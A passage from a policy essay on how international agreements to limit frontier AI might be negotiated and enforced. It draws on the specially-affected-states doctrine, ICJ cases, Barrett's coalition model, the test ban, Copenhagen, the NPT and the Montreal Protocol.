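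The same test could work against the developer states. If the United States and China wrote a rule and wanted it to bind everyone, they would need wide participation, including by specially affected states. Those could be the countries that build AI or the countries it could harm. Heller (2018) writes that the United States has used the doctrine to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful states, and argues that a coherent version would give countries in the Global South considerable power over custom. TWAILR's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* also says that powerful governments have favoured a reading that suits them, especially on the law of war. It adds that a custom may fail to form if specially affected states do not follow the practice.

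A post on the Völkerrechtsblog proposes a middle way, giving more weight to states with sustained practical experience of the subject a rule covers. For AI, this would probably favour countries that build or test models, though a country that had dealt with several attacks by AI agents might also qualify. The 1969 judgment slightly favours interests over power as the test, because the judges remarked that landlocked states would have no interest in joining the convention, which depends on geography rather than naval strength.

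However, this influence is mostly useful for resisting rules, and Barbados wants rules to exist. By refusing to follow a practice, Barbados might help stop an arrangement between the United States and China from becoming universal law, but it could not use the doctrine to take part in negotiating that arrangement.

The International Court of Justice also told the three North Sea governments to hold meaningful negotiations, which a government fails to do if it insists on its own position without considering any change. Denmark and the Netherlands had failed this test by treating equidistance as the only possible answer. A state that flatly rejected all international control over AI would fail it too. But the judges added that an obligation to negotiate does not include an obligation to agree. The duty in this case arose because the three countries claimed the same sea bed, and no court has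 yet held that developer states must negotiate with everyone their AI could harm.

### Why suing is a weak substitute

An exposed state that cannot get into the negotiations can take the matter to the International Court of Justice only if the states involved have consented. Under article 36 of the Court's statute, they can consent by agreeing to refer the case, by accepting the Court's authority in advance or by joining a treaty that sends such disputes there (Tomuschat 2019). The two main developer states, the United States and China, are the hardest to sue because neither has a general acceptance in force. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it, and China has none.

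The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith, a duty in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it argued was also customary international law. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so the other six, including the United States, never had to appear.

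In October 2016 the judges dismissed the three remaining cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. They held that no legal dispute had existed when the islands filed, because the three governments could not have known that the islands accused them of a breach. The islands had criticised nuclear-armed states in general at a conference in Mexico two months before suing, but the majority thought that statement too vague to establish a dispute. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. In 2017 Britain changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude most claims about nuclear weapons.

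A state thinking of suing over AI should first write to the other government, naming the duty it believes that government has broken. It would still face a harder task than the Marshall Islands did, because no treaty contains a promise to negotiate limits on AI. Even if it won, it might not be able to enforce the judgment. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council in 1986 to call for compliance with the judgment it had won against the United States, the United States vetoed the resolution.

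Most lawsuits also come after the damage. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that cross-border harm is inherent in how companies supply AI, and that liability rules confined to national territory are increasingly inadequate. Tran outlines a global system of compensation and accountability but acknowledges that the AI race makes the cooperation this would need harder to achieve.

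An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, like the one Vanuatu obtained on climate change, is a better option for exposed states. The General Assembly can request one by majority vote, and neither the United States nor China can block it. The Assembly could ask whether the duties to prevent harm, notify and cooperate apply to frontier AI, and what they require before a large training run. Nearly 100 states argued their views at the climate hearings, so proceedings on AI would also give many governments a chance to be heard. But the climate opinion came 28 months after the request. At that pace, an opinion on AI requested this month would arrive in spring 2029.

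## Whether fewer parties make agreement easier to reach

If even an advisory opinion on AI might take until 2029, a treaty that all 193 UN members have to agree on could take far longer. Supporters of small-group negotiation start from that worry, and simple arithmetic seems to be on their side. Two states have one relationship to manage. Twenty states form 190 pairs, and 193 states form 18,528. (The number of pairs among n states is n(n − 1)/2.)

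These figures exaggerate the difference, because states rarely bargain one by one. In climate talks, for example, most developing countries speak through a few groups, such as the Alliance of Small Island States. But the members of each group must first agree among themselves, and any of them can later reject what their spokesman accepted.

### The case for small clubs

Moisés Naím's 2009 essay *Minilateralism* is the best-known statement of the case for negotiating among fewer countries. Naím wanted to bring together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem, and he called this the "magic number". For climate change it was about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. Other countries could join later if they accepted the founders' rules.

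By share of computing power, the magic number for frontier AI would be two, which is the reasoning behind a US–China core. Including the places that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them would raise it to five or six. But for AIDS, Naím counted the 19 countries with nearly two thirds of the deaths, so the number can be based on who is harmed by a problem as well as who causes it. If negotiators chose participants for AI by harm, they might invite the countries most exposed to it and leave out some of the chipmakers.

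The political scientist David Victor makes a similar argument about climate talks. In *Making the Idea of Climate Clubs a Reality*, he blames part of their failure on the need for consensus among all nations, which made it harder to work with the most relevant ones. In *The Case for Climate Clubs*, he recommends designing small groups to take in more members and link up with each other over time.

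Critics doubt that the clubs would work this well. Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl find that clubs can make bargaining more efficient but struggle to settle who should bear the costs. Clubs that only state shared aims are easy to set up but have little legal force. Clubs that reward members and punish outsiders are the hardest to set up, and nobody has yet tested whether they would stop countries from leaving the effort to others. Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), an early reply to Naím, complained that the debate almost ignored law and legitimacy.

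### How many states would stay in

An agreement also has to last. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many states would stay in a treaty if any of them could leave. He imagines identical states that each choose whether to restrain themselves. A state that restrains itself loses c and gives a benefit b to every state, including itself. If z states restrain themselves, each of them gets bz − c, and each of the others gets bz.

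Suppose there are 20 states, b is 3 and c is 10. A state acting alone would give up 10 to gain 3, so no state would act alone. The table shows what happens if several act together.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | – |

Three members would lose by restraining themselves, so they would give up the treaty. Four members would each gain 2. None of them would leave, because the other three would then give up the treaty and the one that left would get nothing. A fifth member would get 5 by staying but 12 by leaving, because the other four would carry on without it. It would therefore leave, and the treaty would settle at four members.

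In general, the stable number is the smallest whole number above c/b (here 10/3). If c/b is a whole number, a group of exactly that size breaks even. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, a 2026 review of this literature, cites a similar result from a more complicated model. Under a common assumption about costs and benefits, at most four countries would stay in, however many exist.

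This is not a very encouraging argument for small groups, though it is sometimes taken as one. The four members and sixteen outsiders gain 200 in total, while all twenty would gain 1,000 if everyone took part. The treaty is small because the other sixteen states prefer to let the four members do the work, and those outsiders do much better than the members.

In Barrett's model, a large treaty can be stable only when states gain little from it. Suppose that contributing costs a state 149 (c) and gives every state a benefit of 1 (b). In a world of 150 states, all 150 will join, because the treaty would collapse if any one of them stayed out. Each state then receives 150 at a cost of 149, a net gain of only 1. Barrett concludes that states are least able to cooperate when they most need to.

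Barrett thinks the members could not credibly threaten to abandon the treaty for good if anyone left. In theory, patient states could hold a treaty of any size together with this threat. But if one of twenty states left, the other nineteen would still be getting 47 each, and they would lose all of it by carrying out the threat.

A penalty on outsiders works better, provided the members are willing to impose it. In the example, joining always costs a state 10 and brings it an extra 3, so any penalty above 7 would make joining worthwhile. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The economist William Nordhaus proposes a club for climate change in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*. He notes that the Kyoto Protocol, as first designed, would have covered 63 per cent of the world's emissions in 1990, but by 2012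 it covered barely a fifth.

Barrett's model assumes that all states are alike and that negotiating takes no time or effort. It is about whether states stay in an agreement, so it cannot show whether four governments would reach one faster than forty.

### When one defector can undo the rest

Another assumption of the model is that each state's restraint helps a little, whatever the others do. This is roughly true of greenhouse gases, and perhaps of break-ins by AI agents, since fewer careless developers would probably mean fewer break-ins. It is not true of superintelligence if a single uncontrolled system could harm everyone.

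Suppose three of the twenty states can build such a system. If all three hold back, every state in the world gains 60, but each of the three loses 10 by holding back. If any of them goes ahead, no state gains anything. Each of the three therefore gets 50 from a complete agreement and nothing if it leaves, because the other two would have no reason to continue. None of them can benefit from the others' restraint while going ahead itself, and the same would be true with ten capable states.

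But an agreement between only two of the three capable states would be worthless, whereas four of Barrett's twenty states could still do some good. Every capable state has to join, regardless of how many states join in total. The other seventeen would not have to restrain themselves, although some might have to stop supplying chips to a country that broke the agreement.

The agreement could still fail. A state might expect to gain more than 50 by winning the race, or suspect another state of cheating and see no point in holding back alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models considerations like these as a game in which two states choose whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner would gain, how much harm losing control would do and how uncertain the technology is. The paper argues that self-interest could lead both states to a moratorium.

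A key question in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is how much breaking an agreement first would improve a state's chance of winning. If inspectors could detect a breach almost immediately, that state might have only hours to do something decisive. A two-state agreement with slow inspections could therefore be less stable than a larger one with fast inspections.

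Even a well-monitored agreement between two states might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which one country starts six months behind the other. Both stop improving their models but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can advance. At first the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six.

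The other country therefore has less and less time to respond, and deterring a breach takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. Gan chose the assumptions behind these figures for illustration, so 19 months is not a forecast. But the problem would arise in any pause that let computing power keep growing, which is a good reason to limit chips as well as training runs.

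Two-party treaties have also failed. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a class of missiles indefinitely. Scher and colleagues note that the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty.

If development keeps getting cheaper, as Adan expects, more states will have to join, and an agreement that was complete in 2026 could have gaps by 2030.

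### The test ban of 1963

Supporters of negotiating in small groups can point to the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began their final talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the text on 25 July. The treaty was open to every state, and 116 countries have signed it, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

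The talks were informal. In *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had suggested doing without a chairman or strict procedures. The three delegations totaled only about two dozen people. That day they settled the two remaining disputes over the draft. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a withdrawal clause.

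But the talks in Moscow came after eight years of effort. A UN subcommittee of five countries first took up the subject in May 1955, and the three nuclear powers had been negotiating in Geneva since 1958. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes their disagreement over inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that more than three a year would amount to spying, while the Americans wanted at least eight. In March 1962 a committee of eighteen countries replaced the three-power conference as the main forum, but it did not resolve the disagreement either.

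The same three governments failed in Geneva and succeeded in Moscow, so the number of parties cannot explain the difference. The biggest change was in the subject of the negotiations. On the first day in Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer and refused all inspections. Harriman and his British colleague then gave up on a complete ban and settled for one that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. The United States and Britain had already drafted a text for such a ban in August 1962.

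The politics had changed too. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both leaders wrote of the need for new efforts at arms control. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records Harriman's suspicion that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that China would be isolated. If he was right, the prospect of a wide membership helped three countries to agree.

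Countries without the bomb had also pressured the three powers. The UN General Assembly passed about a dozen resolutions on testing. When India proposed one in 1961, the Kennedy administration replied that the proper way to ban testing was through a treaty among the countries able to test. American officials now make a similar distinction when they reject global control of AI, but they are not proposing a treaty among the countries able to build it.

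The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was negotiated quickly, but France and China never signed it. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States also began preparing larger underground tests within weeks of the agreement. The treaty still did a lot of good, because every test that did not take place meant less radioactive fallout. An AI agreement that left out two capable countries might achieve much less.

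The founders also kept control over later changes. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all three founders, according to the treaty text reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963). In 1988 six countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests. Enough others supported them to force a conference in January 1991, but the United States made clear that it would block any change.

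For AI, the closest equivalent to the 1963 Moscow test ban would be an agreement limited to what the United States and China can already check without inspecting each other's laboratories. They might reach one in ten days, as the negotiators in Moscow did, but it would probably not include a cap on secret training runs.

### Copenhagen in 2009

At the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, a small group of countries negotiated within a very large conference. The UN climate convention had 194 parties, and more than 40,000 people applied to attend. Two years of talks had produced a draft of nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets marking disagreements, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

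On the last scheduled day, a group of leaders and senior officials tried to rescue the Copenhagen conference. Bodansky (2010), in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*, counts about 25 of them, while the American delegation spoke of about 30 countries. By late evening they had a short political text. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and promised poorer countries close to $30 billion over three years and $100 billion a year by 2020.

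The small group agreed in a day on an accord that the full conference had failed to reach in two years, but it left out the hardest part, binding cuts in emissions. Rich countries could each choose their own target, and developing countries would list the actions they planned to take. Negotiating in a smaller group did not make the United States and China any more willing to accept limits.

The text then had to go back to the rest of the conference. President Barack Obama announced the agreement before flying home, and many delegates first read about it on the internet. The closing session began at three in the morning, and the Danish chairman gave the parties an hour to consider a document most of them had not helped write. Tuvalu said announcing a deal before showing it to the conference was disrespectful. Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan also objected. After arguing through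 the night, the conference agreed only to "take note" of the accord.

All the developed countries and most developing ones wanted to adopt the deal, including many that had been excluded from drafting it. The drafting group had included Grenada for the small islands, Lesotho for the poorest countries and Ethiopia for the African Union. Grenada defended the process as "sincere and legitimate". But Tuvalu, another small island state, refused to accept the result, so including a representative of each group was not enough to secure the agreement of all its members.

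The objectors could block the accord because the parties had never agreed on a voting rule, so they could decide only by consensus. Papua New Guinea had asked at the start of the conference for decisions by a two-thirds majority. The accord would very probably have passed under that rule. The failure to adopt it is therefore as much evidence about the effect of requiring consensus as about the effect of the conference's size.

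By 10 February 2010, more than ninety countries responsible for over 80 per cent of emissions had sent in their plans or asked to associate themselves with the accord. *Side payments*, a paper on building climate clubs, notes that every party accepted the 2°C goal at Cancún a year after the accord. A small group's text can evidently become the basis for a wider agreement, even after a bad start. The Danish hosts could have avoided some of the anger by showing the text to everyone before announcing it, which would have taken a few hours.

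### How long treaties take

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that new treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence might not speed this up dramatically. But the time varies widely. The table gives approximate times for five agreements, counted from the first serious talks or, for the last agreement, from the accident that prompted it.

| Agreement | Main negotiators | Time to agree the text | Time from text to legal force |
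|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 3 to 18 states | 8 years | 11 weeks |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 18 states, led by 2 | 5½ years | 20 months |
| UN climate convention, 1992 | About 150 states | 15 months | 22 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | About 160 states | 32 months | 7 years |
| Early warning of nuclear accidents, 1986 | Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 5 months | 1 month |

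The two agreements with the fewest negotiators took the longest to write, though five famous treaties are not a fair sample, partly because they leave out negotiations that never produced a text. What a treaty requires of states seems to matter more than the number of negotiators. The nuclear weapons treaties restricted the most powerful weapons in the world, whereas the 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions. The convention on nuclear accidents mainly obliges a country to warn others when radiation may cross its borders, and governments agreed on it five months after the explosion at Chernobyl.

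Small groups have a clearer advantage once the text is ready. The test ban needed only three ratifications to take effect. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it.

Most of these periods are very long by the standards of AI. Barely four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT, less time than governments needed to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall almost twentyfold in the 32 months it took to write the Kyoto Protocol. A ceiling on computation that seemed strict when talks opened would be very loose by the time anyone signed, and useless after another seven years.

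Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review several proposals for keeping the threshold up to date in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. One would have all parties meet at least once a year to revise it. Other researchers think it needs revising as often as every couple of months. No conference of 193 governments could work at that pace, so a universal treaty would need a small technical body to adjust the numbers, like the one in the MIRI draft.

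Countries could also agree on some parts of an AI agreement sooner than others. A duty to warn other countries about an escaped agent would require little of most states, and after this summer many governments would see why it is needed. All 193 states could perhaps agree on that within months, as they nearly did after Chernobyl. A ceiling on training would require the United States and China to give up something they value, and they could take years to agree on it even if they negotiated alone.

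## Whether states left out of the drafting keep the rules

A few governments can write a treaty quickly, but the countries they left out may not follow it. Adan expects this to happen with any AI agreement that excludes countries for long. Supporters of small-group negotiation expect most outsiders to join once they see the terms. But a government can join for the sake of aid and do very little to comply, or stay out and follow the rules anyway.

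### How Washington and Moscow wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, while every other member promised never to acquire any. A cap on AI that left two countries permanently ahead would create a similar division.

Officially, a committee of eighteen countries negotiated the treaty in Geneva, but its co-chairs, the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote most of it. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) described the process in a confidential history that is now public. By December 1966, American and Soviet negotiators had tentatively agreed on the two central articles in private talks. Washington's allies knew about the talks but had no say in the wording, and West Germany's chancellor publicly attacked the chief American negotiator.

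Other countries had more influence on the later articles. In September 1967 Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed several additions. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) uses declassified American papers to show why US officials took them seriously. The officials needed the support of countries without nuclear weapons, and knew that these countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The table compares what these countries asked for with what they got.

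| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear technology | A right to develop it, and a promise to "facilitate" exchanges instead of the "duty" to share that Mexico wanted |
| Nuclear disarmament | A promise to negotiate "in good faith", with no dates or specific measures |
| Regular reviews | A conference every five years if a majority asks for one |
| A time limit | 25 years, then a conference on whether to extend the treaty |
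| Control over amendments | No amendment binds a country that has not ratified it |
| Protection against nuclear attack | Nothing in the treaty, and a Security Council resolution that added no new obligations |
| Inspections for the nuclear powers too | Voluntary offers from the United States and Britain, but not from the Soviet Union |

During negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union proposed that amendments approved by a majority including all the nuclear powers would bind every member. Other countries objected, and the American and Soviet co-chairs gave way, although the nuclear powers kept a veto over amendments. The MIRI draft treaty would let two governments change everyone's obligations, so it offers outsiders less protection than Washington and Moscow did in 1968.

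The co-chairs took the draft to the UN General Assembly that spring. On 13 May they estimated that only 60 to 80 of the 124 members would support their resolution as it stood. *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, a journal article, describes the last changes as amendments to meet the wishes of non-nuclear states. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called them "cosmetic changes", meant to win wider support without affecting the substance. The changes won that support, and on 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. On 1 July, 62 countries signed it.

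Countries that could have built a bomb had the most bargaining power. The co-chairs spent many months on the inspection arrangements that West Germany and its neighbours wanted, and the Soviet Union would not agree to ratify until West Germany was about to sign. Ghana and Kenya were angry that the United States was pressing them to endorse the treaty when South Africa, which was close to having a bomb, would not promise to sign it. The two countries also wanted better protection against nuclear attack and did not get it. Both had still joined by the end of 1970.

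### Who stayed out, and who cheated

Helping to draft a treaty does not guarantee that a country will join it. India and Brazil were both members of the Geneva committee that negotiated the NPT, and both refused to join the treaty, Brazil until 1998. India and the committee's other non-aligned members had pressed for a balanced treaty, and in 1965 the General Assembly accepted five principles they had proposed, according to IDSA's *NPT@50*. But India rejected the final text because it left the nuclear powers almost free to keep their weapons.

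India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. France had refused its seat on the committee that negotiated the treaty, and the committee's founders had not invited China, but both countries joined the treaty in 1992.

Well over a hundred countries with no place on the committee joined the treaty. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Many parties had a reason to join a treaty they found unfair, because their neighbours would be making the same promise. Nigeria, for example, still disliked parts of the text in 1968 but decided it was the best available and that African states should sign it to keep their continent free of nuclear weapons.

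Iraq, Libya and North Korea secretly worked on nuclear weapons while they were parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of them had been on the committee that drafted it, but neither had most of the countries that complied. Romania, which had argued over the draft as a member of the committee in Geneva, revealed in 1992 that its former communist government had secretly separated a little plutonium. There are too few cases to prove much, but fear of enemies and the character of the government seem to explain cheating better than whether a country helped draft the treaty.

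A country can also follow the rules while it prepares to leave. American officials warned in the 1960s that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could legally get close to having a bomb, a stage called "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly build one, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* shows. A treaty that capped AI training but let countries keep buying chips would carry the same risk, regardless of who drafted it.

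### The grievance behind the 2017 ban treaty

The most lasting complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty concerns its promise to negotiate disarmament. When Burr wrote in 2018, the United States and Russia had cut their arsenals to about 85 per cent below Cold War levels. But both still have thousands of warheads and are modernising their forces.

Burr finds that disappointment over this promise contributed to support for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it at the UN. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and it took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. It now has 75 parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined, and all nine boycotted its first review conference, which ended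 in early December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

States without nuclear weapons drafted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in a forum open to every country. The nuclear powers chose to stay away rather than being excluded, and the treaty has not made any of them give up a warhead. If 120 countries without frontier developers wrote a treaty against superintelligence, they could expect a similar response from the United States and China.

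The countries behind the ban on nuclear weapons stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept the promises they had made in it, adding the ban as a second treaty. Their grievance has considerably weakened the nuclear powers' moral authority, but so far it has not caused a rush to acquire nuclear weapons.

Countries without nuclear weapons may not keep complying with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 2026, its review conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, then warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would go on keeping their commitments if the nuclear powers did not keep their own. But according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the conference failed mainly because of a dispute over a paragraph saying that Iran could never acquire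 nuclear weapons. That dispute had little to do with who wrote the treaty in the 1960s.

Pakistan's fear of gatekeeping in AI resembles the older fear of second-class status in nuclear agreements. Founding states may be tempted to respond in the same way, with a vague promise to share the benefits or relax the limits later. The nuclear record suggests that such a promise can persuade states to sign and then become the main source of resentment. A promise with specific dates and amounts would be harder to neglect.

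### How the ozone treaty brought in China and India

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators and aerosols. Some developing countries, including Mexico and Egypt, signed it at once, but most did not. The most important holdouts were China and India. They used few of these chemicals per person, but hundreds of millions of their people did not yet have a refrigerator. If both countries had used CFCs in the refrigerators these people would buy, they could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere.

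The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so that producers could not escape the rules by moving their factories there. A country that stayed out could lose its supply of CFCs if it made none of its own, and could lose customers if it exported refrigerators.

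The parties could reward compliance by exempting non-members that already followed the rules. Taiwan, which could not join, still followed the protocol's timetable, largely to protect its exports. The same approach might work for Taiwan in an AI agreement.

The trade measures put less pressure on China and India, which could make CFCs themselves and had huge markets at home. Both said they would not join without help to obtain the substitutes. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Britain offered at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The fund as a whole would have $160 million for the first three years, and up to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

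The additional $80 million came to about four cents per person in the two countries. That was only the first payment, and the fund has since received more than $4 billion for developing countries worldwide, which is still a low price for protecting the ozone layer.

Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, conclude that the fund played a key role in China's decisions to join and comply. But they also find that China wanted to appear responsible and cooperative, and that the agency in charge of implementing the protocol saw a chance to expand its powers. Extra administrative staff and expertise then helped the government carry out its commitments, which money alone probably could not have achieved.

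The founders also offered more than money. China and India sent delegations to London and bargained over an amendment to the protocol before they joined. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) changed the preamble to recognise "the developmental needs of developing countries", and a new voting rule gave those countries half the say over the fund. The protocol therefore supports letting latecomers renegotiate more than it supports expecting them to sign an existing text.

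Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been good but uneven. The Soviet Union had helped to negotiate it, but Russia, whose economy had collapsed, missed the 1996 deadline for ending production and needed foreign money to close its factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government had joined the protocol in good faith but could not control every factory. Emissions fell again after it acted against illegal producers.

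### The investment agreement that never reached outsiders

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment, one of Adan's examples, was supposed to protect foreign investors. The OECD's members, mostly rich countries, began negotiating it in 1995 and planned to settle the text among themselves before getting developing countries to agree to it, according to India Environment Portal's *MAIght of OECD* (2000). The chairman's report, OECD's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1998), still described the agreement as open to non-members just before the negotiators missed their April 1998 deadline.

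In October 1998 France's prime minister, Lionel Jospin, withdrew from the talks. European Sources Online reported that he wanted new negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO) with "all the players, notably developing countries". The OECD gave up on the talks that December. Jospin objected partly to who was missing, which gives some support to Adan's interpretation.

But Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, points to many disagreements among the negotiators themselves and strong opposition from parts of civil society. No excluded country had to decide whether to sign or obey the agreement.

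What happened next also complicates the argument for inclusion. Governments took the subject to the WTO, where developing countries had seats. Many of those countries opposed it, and in 2004 the members dropped it from that round of trade talks. Including more countries from the start might only have made the negotiations fail sooner, though an earlier failure would have avoided three years of drafting at the OECD.

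### What survey experiments have found

Inclusion might affect compliance through public opinion. If people see an international body as legitimate, their government may find it easier to do what the body asks. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg tested part of this idea with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States.

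The polling company YouGov ran the survey online between September and November 2016. A computer randomly assigned each person to one of seven groups. Six groups each read a short positive description of an international organisation, for instance that it held its meetings in public or gave an equal say in its decisions. The seventh read none. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. They did this for the UN's work on military conflict, the UN's work on climate change and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

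All six descriptions raised confidence when the researchers combined the results. The effects, in points on the scale, were:

- 0.53 for strengthening democracy within countries;
- 0.46 for making decisions efficiently;
- 0.43 for making decisions openly;
- 0.38 for sharing benefits equally;
- 0.37 for solving problems effectively;
- 0.26 for giving an equal say in decisions.

The largest effect was about as big as the difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF among people who read no description. The description closest to the demand that every state help write the rules had the smallest effect. When the researchers looked at each organisation separately, describing an equal say had no statistically significant effect on confidence in any of them. None of the six descriptions had a significant effect for climate change, although the smaller samples made effects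 harder to detect.

Dellmuth and colleagues also discuss earlier research that supports inclusion more strongly. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found in 2013 that people regarded global environmental governance as more legitimate when civil society groups took part. Those groups are campaigners and associations, though, not excluded governments. Tana Johnson found that people think less of organisations that give special privileges to powerful countries such as the United States and Russia.

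None of these studies was about AI. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may expect more of organisations with more authority, which could explain why the descriptions mattered most for the IMF and least for the UN's climate work. A body that could halt a training run would have a lot of authority, so its procedures might matter more to the public than those of a body that only organised discussions.

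The experiment measured confidence right after people read one sentence, whereas a real institution's reputation builds over years. It also did not measure whether governments complied, and a customs service does not stop chip smugglers just because voters' confidence in an AI agency is 5.3 points instead of 5. The findings give founders a reason to work openly and produce results, but they are weak evidence that a treaty written by a few countries would fail.

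### Whose compliance an AI limit would need

The number of countries that must cooperate depends heavily on where the limit is set. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. Under favourable conditions, they would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in less than twelve days, but would need more than three years to reach 10^26, the threshold Belfield uses. A developer would need about 13,000 chips and a much larger building to reach 10^26 in three months.

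If the ceiling on training were 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to watch almost every country, because the thousand chips needed to exceed it would be a tiny fraction of the number already smuggled into China. At 10^26, they could concentrate on countries able to supply and power large data centres, at least until developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

Some of those countries host, or soon will host, very large computing clusters. Malaysia has become an important host. The United Arab Emirates and American companies are building a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power, as much as several nuclear reactors produce. For the rules to work there, the Emirati government would have to let inspectors in and shut down any forbidden training run.

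Chips can also pass through countries where nobody intends to use them. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Malaysia then began requiring permits to export American AI chips. Customs officers in such countries would have to open crates, question buyers and look for false paperwork to enforce a worldwide limit, even though other countries would often get most of the benefit.

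Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, ran a secret network that supplied Libya's nuclear weapons programme using a factory in Malaysia and traders in Dubai. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were both parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither was trying to build a bomb. But the treaty mainly restricted governments, and the network exploited weak controls on private companies.

The Security Council responded in 2004 by ordering every UN member to adopt laws against this kind of trade. Its fifteen members wrote the order, and no other state had to ratify it. Many countries have since passed such laws, but the Council could not make every government carry out the order. Large gaps remain, partly because some governments lack trained inspectors and others have more urgent problems.

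Countries could also shelter developers trying to escape limits elsewhere, as Milei's offer to AI companies suggests. Those developers would still need chips and electricity, so suppliers could limit the damage by refusing to sell to them. Suppliers would have less control over a team that took a model's weights and only wanted to adapt them, since that can require much less computing power than training a new model.

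Barbados is unlikely to host a frontier training run, so its refusal to sign would do little direct harm to a compute cap. Its moral claim to a say does not depend on how much harm it could do. But anyone who argues that a treaty would fail without Barbados has to name what Barbados would do differently if it joined.

### Consent, payment and pressure

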